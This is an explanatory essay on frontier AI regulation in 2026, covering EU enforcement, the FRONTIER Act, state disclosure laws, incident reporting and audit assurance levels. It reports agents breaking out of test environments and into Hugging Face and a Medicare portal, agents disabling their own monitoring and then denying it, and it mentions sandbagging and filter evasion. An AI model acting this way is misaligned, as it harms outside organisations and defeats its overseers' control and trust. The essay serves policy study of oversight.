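The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In its account of its enforcement powers, the AI Office calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers in reserve. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), by Andreas Mätzler, reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, whose firm represents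 AI companies in these dealings, had found the Office very cooperative during the preceding year, but he thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

The summer's break-ins are the harder cases. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

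*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The code does cover the period before release, and signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law it interprets. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

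The AI Office may also have too few people. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, but the code's lead drafters wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. If a standard lets companies set their own numerical limits, officials must be able to judge whether those limits are well argued or just convenient for the company. After four months, the published record contains requests for information but no fines, which is too little to show whether the Office can do this.

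### Must the benefits outweigh the risk?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US bill proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set a different standard. Federally licensed private assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would judge whether the largest developers control catastrophic risk well enough. Controls would be good enough if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for example through an AI-assisted weapon or an AI that evades control.

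Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $100 billion of benefits, and the only catastrophe to consider would cost $5 trillion. The model passes if the probability of that catastrophe is below 2%, since 2% of $5 trillion is $100 billion. If credible experts put the probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss ranges from $5 billion to $500 billion, and the assessor could honestly pass or fail the model.

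Better forecasts wouldn't fix the test's other problems. If the probability is 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the probability to 0.1% and the expected loss to $5 billion. The safeguard is well worth its cost, but the company can pass without it because the test compares total benefit with total risk. British workplace safety law avoids this problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

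The test is also very lenient toward smaller catastrophes. Taken literally, with benefits and harms measured in money, it would pass a model with $100 billion of benefits even if the model were certain to cause one incident with $2 billion of damage. If the possible harm includes human extinction, the result depends on how much value the assessor gives to everyone who might have lived. The people who benefit also may not be the ones who bear the risk.

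An assessor could apply this test in easy cases. A model that gives substantial help with biological weapons and has no working safeguards should fail, and a modest improvement on a well-understood model should usually pass. In cases between these, an assessor would need forecasts of benefits, which would come largely from the developer. The bill requires applicants for a licence to describe their benchmarks, methods, staff and procedure for correcting faults, but not a way to estimate benefits.

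In practice, assessors would probably apply the benchmarks in their approved plans and treat the test of whether benefits outweigh risks as a general aim. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for assessments, and could turn that aim into usable limits. An assessor could still lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the test, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. After a disaster, few people would accept that the benefits had outweighed the risk. A prudent assessor would therefore list every weakness it could find, which might improve safety but could also make serious warnings harder to notice among trivial ones.

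### Fixed in law or left to specialists?

The bill's vagueness is partly deliberate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees the decision not to write today's technical tests into statute as one of the bill's main strengths. He expects such tests to become miscalibrated as models change, and perhaps eventually irrelevant, since the important risks may come from how customers adapt and deploy a model. Licensed assessors could update their methods without waiting for Congress, and would compete to do the work well. The bill's own definition of a frontier model could become outdated in the way King fears. It relies partly on a threshold for the computing power used in training, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less.

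The Business Software Alliance, whose members include IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, also distrusts tests written by legislators, but it wants international standards to come first. In August 2026 it opposed SB 813, a California bill to register IVOs, even after amendments removed a plan for state-written standards. The alliance objects that applicants could propose their own benchmarks without independent validation, and that the bill does not require accreditation. It warns that state approval might lend credibility to assessors of very different quality.

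Much of this criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act too. If each assessor uses its own tests, buyers cannot compare the results, and developers have a reason to prefer the assessor that tests least. King hopes that reputation and the threat of losing a licence will keep assessors rigorous. But he also expects developers to avoid slow or expensive assessors, and careful assessments often take longer and cost more.

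The drawback of the alliance's remedy is that it relies on risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies can largely carry out themselves. The alliance considers state-designated auditors premature, and if Europe's experience with high-risk AI is a guide, companies could be relying on these measures for years. The alliance also represents companies that would have to pay for the audits, which is a reason to be more sceptical of its timetable than of its point about comparability.

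King's essay contains a better answer to that point. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, already develops ways to measure what advanced models can do, and King wants Congress to fund it heavily. The center could publish common tests and revise them every few months, while the law set the duty and licensed assessors applied the tests. Where experts already know how to measure a risk, common tests would stop each assessor from inventing its own definition of success. Competing assessors could still look for dangers the common tests missed.

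### A minimum with higher tiers

A single standard easy enough for every company to meet also gives the best ones no credit for doing more. Brookings proposes an enforceable minimum for everybody and voluntary higher tiers that the market rewards. Companies and civil society would develop the standards under government supervision, and inspectors would keep checking compliance. Brookings takes the idea of tiers from cybersecurity, where one weak company can expose many others, and compares the gradual raising of standards to the move from 1G to 5G in mobile phones.

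Standards for protecting model weights, for example, could have several tiers. The lowest could require a company to withstand the attacker described in the European code, a criminal group with €1 million to spend. A higher tier could require it to withstand a much better funded group, and the top tier a determined national intelligence service. RAND found that the highest grade of protection is not yet possible, so the top tier would be empty for now, but companies would know what to aim for. A bank choosing between two models could pay more for the better protected one without understanding either company's security.

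The higher, voluntary tiers need performance tests, because a tier that only required more meetings and documents would reward companies for paperwork. These tiers work best for qualities that customers want for themselves, such as reliability and confidentiality, so the compulsory minimum has to be strict about harm to outsiders.

Tiers might also change what companies lobby for. A developer that has already paid to reach a higher tier gains if the government makes that tier the new minimum, because its rivals then have to bear the same cost. The developer might therefore support stricter rules, but it might also promote expensive requirements that do little for safety and keep smaller competitors out. The public supervisor would need to ask for evidence that each new minimum reduces risk.

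## What must companies disclose, and does disclosure change what they do?

California, New York and Illinois, the three American states with frontier AI laws, mostly require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them. None of the three states has set a minimum level of safety or higher tiers above it. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow a year later.

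### What the state laws have in common

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, concludes that a company covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too.

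A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards the company would then apply, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the description to be "in detail". Neither wording sets a minimum, so a company that has to describe its use of outside assessors could apparently comply by writing that it seldom uses any.

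The company must also publish a report with each new model. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. A model card can serve as this report. About every three months, large developers also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

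Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years.

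California and Illinois also protect employees who assess or manage these risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers there must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. New York has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
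| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Registration with the state** | None | Every two years | Every year |
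| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Where California and New York differed, Illinois generally took the stricter version, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois also added a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to put their test summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

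Much of what California's SB 53 requires was already common practice. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Bloomberg Law (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025) that the companies the law would cover "are basically already doing these things". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the think tank CSIS, finds that the more demanding bills failed while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Such a law is unlikely to change much at the companies that were already the most open, but it can bring the others up to their level and stop any company from dropping these practices.

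### An industry version and an accounting version

Anthropic proposed such a law itself, and one reason it gave was to prevent companies from backing out. Its proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), was published in July, twelve weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. The proposed law would require the largest developers to publish a framework, certify that they follow it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would also protect employees who report a lie. Anthropic's example thresholds were about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The revenue figure is a fifth of the one the states chose.

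Anthropic opposed rigid government standards for much the same reason as King, and said its proposal would give policymakers evidence about whether they need stricter rules. But the proposal doesn't require companies to report incidents, which are perhaps the best available evidence that a framework isn't working. The states added a requirement to report them.

The AI Disclosures Project, which Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss lead at the Social Science Research Council, a New York nonprofit, argues that disclosure should work more like accounting. O'Reilly set out the idea in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023). Financial statements are useful because companies use much the same figures to run their businesses, report them on a regular schedule, and follow shared rules about what each figure means. O'Reilly wants AI companies to agree on a set of operating measurements and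 report them regularly, starting with the ones they already use to monitor and control their models. For example, a company might report each quarter how many accounts it closed for attempted cyberattacks and how many such attempts its filters missed in spot checks.

Unlike a model card, such reports would let readers follow a company from quarter to quarter, including long after a release, and see if it stopped reporting an unflattering figure. The figures would also be harder to fake, because managers rely on them for their own decisions.

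Unlike accounting, though, safety has no common unit. Two companies could count "attempted cyberattacks" so differently that their totals couldn't be compared, and nobody yet knows what to count for loss of control. Somebody also has to write the definitions. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, emphasizes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She also makes the comparison with accounting, where in the US a specialist nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules that auditors hold companies to. She thinks the state laws leave both the rules and the checking to the AI companies.

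### What counts as an incident?

The laws require companies to report only "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

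According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the list while considering the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how much this leaves out. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

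On a plain reading of SB 53, OpenAI may never have been subject to California's 15-day deadline for reporting the breach. The breach apparently injured nobody and fell far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, as in the FRONTIER Act. Unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk, the incident fits none of the four categories that companies must report. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to tell the victim, so even a prompt report to California's government might not have reached Canberra.

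A later disclosure comes closer to the fourth category. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The duty to report depends on whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company judges that first, and it has an interest in the answer.

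Agents make so many mistakes that reporting all of them would overwhelm a small state office, which is a reason to define reportable incidents narrowly. But unauthorised entry into someone else's computer is rare and serious enough to report even when it causes little damage, and it is the kind of warning that incident systems are meant to collect.

The public would learn little from the official reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. People know about the 19 cases because OpenAI chose to publish them.

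OpenAI has also faced legal action over its agents. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and in late September he subpoenaed the company, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The suit calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

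Rivals may conclude from this that publishing less is safer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the same problem in laws that require companies to disclose their training data. A developer may rationally accept a small penalty for saying nothing rather than make a disclosure that exposes it to a much larger copyright or privacy claim. If a company's voluntary account of an incident can become evidence in court, while silence breaks no law, the company is worse off for being candid. A broader reporting duty would reduce that disadvantage because every company would have to make the same admissions.

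### Do companies become more open?

The longest-running measure of openness in the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. They write 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used in training, and give a point for each one the company satisfies. Companies can submit reports and dispute their scores. The index covers data, labour, energy and economic effects as well as safety. Because it scores what companies reveal, a company with careless practices would score well if it described them fully.

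The average company score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The rise in 2024 is some evidence that outside pressure increases disclosure. After the researchers asked companies to prepare reports, each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The effect did not last. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, records that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30% of those contacted in 2025.

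The fall in the average exaggerates the decline in transparency. For 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, making several harder to satisfy, and added four companies that all scored well below the average. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But some of the decline is real. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14, and Wan and colleagues found companies withholding facts they had disclosed before.

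The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all placed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much better, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. All this evidence predates SB 53, which took effect a few weeks after the latest edition.

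### Did companies change their frameworks openly?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest thing to a before-and-after study of the Californian law. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, he checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, disclosed it.

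Companies had published some account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions Zhu traced. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of them (30%). For another 134, they indicated the general area but not the specific change, as when a company writes that it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive. Zhu's main figure of 64% includes both groups. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, such as to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. A later version dropped the number and the dates, and the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

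Among existing commitments that changed between versions, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. If new commitments also count as changes, the weakened and removed ones make up a little under half of the total, so the frameworks have not necessarily become weaker overall. Companies were also more likely to be silent or vague about weakening a commitment (70%) than about strengthening one (52%). This difference is more telling, though Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything. Changelog writers may simply emphasize additions because they are proudest of them.

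SB 53 seems to have made no difference to how clearly companies disclose changes to their frameworks. Companies left 60% of changes unclear or unmentioned in revisions before 2026, and 67% in revisions after the law took effect. With only three revisions on one side of that date and five on the other, the increase means nothing by itself, but there is no sign of improvement. The law may require the wrong thing. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification, but the justification can be general and need not list the changes. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, but it did not publish one for the largest revision, which dropped the promise to pause.

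A significant weakness of the study is that language models did much of the coding, and no human except Zhu checked it independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change clearly or only vaguely, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework, so each commitment in the framework now carries some legal risk. A company can reduce that risk by keeping its commitments or by making fewer of them.

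Gallagher accuses Anthropic of making fewer enforceable commitments under SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. She says the framework is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, while the more detailed policy stays voluntary. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which suggests that even a supporter of the law will limit what it can be sued for. The framework does promise an itemised changelog, which the law does not require, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the earlier versions from its website, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

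OpenAI faces the opposite accusation, that it failed to do what it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that the company had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the allegation as a possible breach of SB 53. Before the law, such a lapse would have brought OpenAI only some bad publicity. Now the Midas Project could ask the attorney general to enforce a published promise, which is a real change even if he declines.

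However, the maximum fine is only $1 million. When Gallagher wrote in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. If the company were found to have lied about safety, losing customers and recruits would probably hurt it far more than the fine.

### What hygiene grades did in Los Angeles

Better-measured evidence comes from other industries. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a letter grade to display in the window. A restaurant needed an inspection score of 90 out of 100 for an A and 80 for a B. Some cities in the county quickly made display compulsory, while others took longer or left it voluntary.

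Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie used these differences, along with hospital records from the rest of California, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). They found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue began to depend on their hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Jin and Leslie argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop in admissions, so restaurants must also have improved their hygiene. The study became a standard argument for disclosure laws.

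The health result has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so admissions there were bound to fall afterwards. When they applied the same method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. Ho, who now advises the Transparency Index, had earlier found that almost every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so the grades did little to help diners choose.

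The higher scores in Los Angeles could still reflect cleaner kitchens, although inspectors may also have raised some scores of 89 to avoid giving a B. Even so, restaurant grading had advantages that AI disclosure lacks. A county inspector gave the grade, every restaurant faced the same scale, and customers saw the result just before they decided where to eat. Under rules like SB 53, an AI company writes its own safety policy, assesses its own models and posts a summary online.

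### Why publication cannot verify itself

The details that have to stay secret are often the ones a reader would need to check a company's claims. For example, a developer might report that its model gave "limited" help with making a pathogen. A specialist would want to see the questions and the model's answers to judge whether "limited" is accurate, but nobody should publish those, and SB 53 lets the company remove them.

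Outsiders may be unable to verify even simple facts, such as which model a product runs on. In February 2026 Google released an update of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a difficult reasoning benchmark. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance rises materially. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on the new model from the start. Outsiders can only guess from the dates whether she is right, though an engineer at Google could check in minutes.

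Other disclosures are public but take an expert to interpret. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released the same month, as highly capable in cybersecurity. The company wrote near the beginning of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous, but Mowshowitz and another commentator, Steven Adler, read it closely and concluded that it wasn't. Most readers would never have reached page 29, and no independent body existed to settle the disagreement before the model went on sale.

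The company also chooses what to measure. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of four independent tests has a 50% chance of detecting the danger. The chance that at least one test detects it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The chance that at least one misses it is the same, so a company that could choose a single result to publish would almost always have a reassuring one. The state laws limit this selection by requiring companies to summarize all the catastrophic-risk assessments they conduct under their frameworks. But each company writes its own framework and can leave out the tests its models are likely to fail.

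*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic. It acknowledges that developers could understate the risks of their internal models if no outsider can check, but argues that they have only a weak incentive to mislead, because regulators can use their published claims against them if the claims turn out to be false. But a company that lies risks little unless someone eventually learns the truth, through an accident, an employee who speaks up, or an outsider with access to the company's internal systems.

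## What would an auditor examine inside an AI company?

An outsider with access to a company's internal systems could read documents for months and still miss the important ones. Brundage and colleagues have a detailed proposal for what to examine and how much to conclude from it. They want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud
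- unintended behaviour, from a model that deletes important files to one that escapes human control
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customer data
- harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

To test the list, Brundage and colleagues checked it against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The four categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused serious harm. They are broader than the American state laws, which leave out the emotional and social harms, but they omit gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI.

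### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor can assess a model correctly but still reach the wrong conclusion about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen.

A company runs many models, including research versions and versions customised for particular clients, so an auditor may happen to test only the best-behaved one. Even a single model becomes more or less dangerous when the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may carry it out when other software splits the request into harmless-looking steps. A company with excellent filters on its public service may also store its model weights carelessly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters.

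Auditors need to examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of how a company uses its chips can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose. Interviews about who wrote a safety report, and under what pressure, help an auditor decide how much to trust it.

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is a good argument for this approach. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

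### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit gives, not how safe the company is. An auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The table gives their January 2026 estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
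| **AAL-1 (limited)** | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| **AAL-2 (moderate)** | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3 (high)** | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| **AAL-4 (very high)** | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

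At AAL-1, a level of review that some other professions wouldn't call an audit, the auditor examines one AI system. Access is mostly "black-box", which means the auditor sends the system requests and studies the responses. The auditor can also try several versions, switch some filters on and off, read the model's written reasoning, and see a limited set of internal documents. This is enough to notice glaring problems, such as a model that readily writes working attack code. But the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, and can conclude only that a few weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular danger.

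One of the first examples was METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

At AAL-2, the auditor gathers evidence directly instead of relying on the company's account. The auditor can remove every safeguard, inspect samples of training and testing logs, read records of decisions, and interview staff from several departments. This "gray-box" access includes some of the model's internals. By repeating some of the company's tests, the auditor can catch sloppy work and selective reporting. A company that ran four tests and published only the reassuring one would have some difficulty hiding the others. The auditor still assumes that the unexamined parts of the company resemble the examined ones, and that nobody is actively deceiving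 the audit team.

At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years and may examine anything. They have "white-box" access, which includes the weights and training data of every model, and can read internal messages about safety. They also review major decisions as the company makes them. They could reasonably conclude that the company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size, but they still have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

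AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume that a rich and determined company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice, test samples of hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. Even then, someone might invent a new way to cheat or find a flaw in trusted cryptography. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need this level to check compliance with an AI agreement between the United States and China.

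For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are out of reach

To reach the higher levels of assurance, auditors must establish that the company has left nothing out, which is much harder than checking what it has shown them. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick, or an engineer could disable a safety feature in seconds.

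Auditors could limit what a company can hide by accounting for its computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and the auditors can explain 98% of their use. Over 90 days, the unexplained 2% comes to 4.32 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those hours are enough for a training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Retraining an existing model to ignore its safeguards would take far less computing power. The auditors would therefore need nearly complete records and a way to tell whether someone had falsified them.

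The evidence an auditor would need to reach a firm conclusion is also what a company most wants to keep secret. One solution is to vet the auditors thoroughly and give each one access to only some of the secrets. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it. Such proofs still need too much computation to be practical for large models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a different system, which let evaluators test a model while both sides kept their secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

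Finally, the auditors would need all of this to work continuously, since a company that passes on Monday can change its systems on Tuesday.

### An invented AAL-2 audit

Suppose a company tells customers that "our safeguards block help with biological weapons" and asks an auditor to check the claim at AAL-2. The lead auditor hires biosecurity specialists and a firm that tests computer security, but takes responsibility for the whole audit, which lasts four months. The company and figures are invented, but the steps follow Brundage and colleagues' recommendations.

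The claim is too vague to test, so the auditor first turns it into three statements:

- Every route by which outsiders can use the model has working filters.
- Fewer than 1% of skilled attempts to get around the filters obtain substantial help.
- Nobody can exempt a customer from the filters without written approval from the head of safety.

The auditor records the tests and the pass mark before starting, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The contract excludes theft of the model weights from the audit, and the final report must state this clearly.

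The company then hands over its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough to release, along with release checklists, incident reports and a list of every version in use. If the company withholds a document without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it. The version list shows that outsiders can reach the model through the company's app, a programming interface and a cloud partner. The company has never tested the filters on the partner's service.

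For the technical work, the auditor receives the model as customers use it and a second version with no safeguards. The second version gives expert help with biology, so safety depends heavily on the filters, which would hardly matter if the model knew almost nothing about the subject. The auditor also checks for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor runs these tests in a secure environment that the company cannot watch, because engineers who saw the questions could adjust the filters to block those questions and little else. To confirm that the company supplied the right model, the auditor compares statistical patterns in its output with those of the public version.

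The auditor interviews the people who build the filters, sell the product and answer alerts at night. A salesperson mentions that exempting a trusted customer usually takes one quick message. The auditor checks the records and finds 40 exemptions, 6 of them without written approval.

The specialists repeat a sample of the company's own tests and get similar results. They then make 300 attempts to get around the filters on the app and 300 more through the programming interface, and all of them fail. If each attempt on a route had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so each route just meets the pass mark with 95% confidence. But a success rate slightly below 1% would still mean nearly 200 successes in 20,000 attempts, and real attackers may be more inventive than the specialists. On the partner's service, which runs an outdated filter,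 9 of 100 attempts succeed.

The auditor sends the company draft findings that the claim holds for two routes and fails for the third, and that staff have ignored the approval rule. The company may correct factual errors, and it finds written approvals for two of the six exemptions in another filing system. The auditor lowers the number of exemptions without written approval to four. The company has also updated the partner's filter and asks the auditor to drop the finding about it. The auditor tests the service again, and none of 300 attempts gets past the filter. The auditor reports both the original failure and the repair. The company objects that this is unfair, and the auditor includes the objection in the final record.

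The board receives the full report. The public gets a summary that leaves out the test questions and attack methods, and the auditor confirms that the summary is fair. The summary might read: "We found with moderate assurance that the filters met the agreed standard on all three routes as of 1 May. One route failed before the company repaired it. Four customer exemptions lacked the required approval. We did not assess whether the model's weights could be stolen."

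The summary also lists events that would void the conclusion, including further training of the model, a change to the filters, a new tool or partner, evidence that someone has stolen the weights, and a newly discovered attack that works. Even if none of these occurs, the conclusion expires after six months. An open-weight version would need a separate assessment because anyone could remove its filters.

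### What assessors got in 2026

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues had suggested something similar as a low-tech way to monitor a company between formal reviews. American bank and nuclear regulators already station inspectors inside the companies they oversee.

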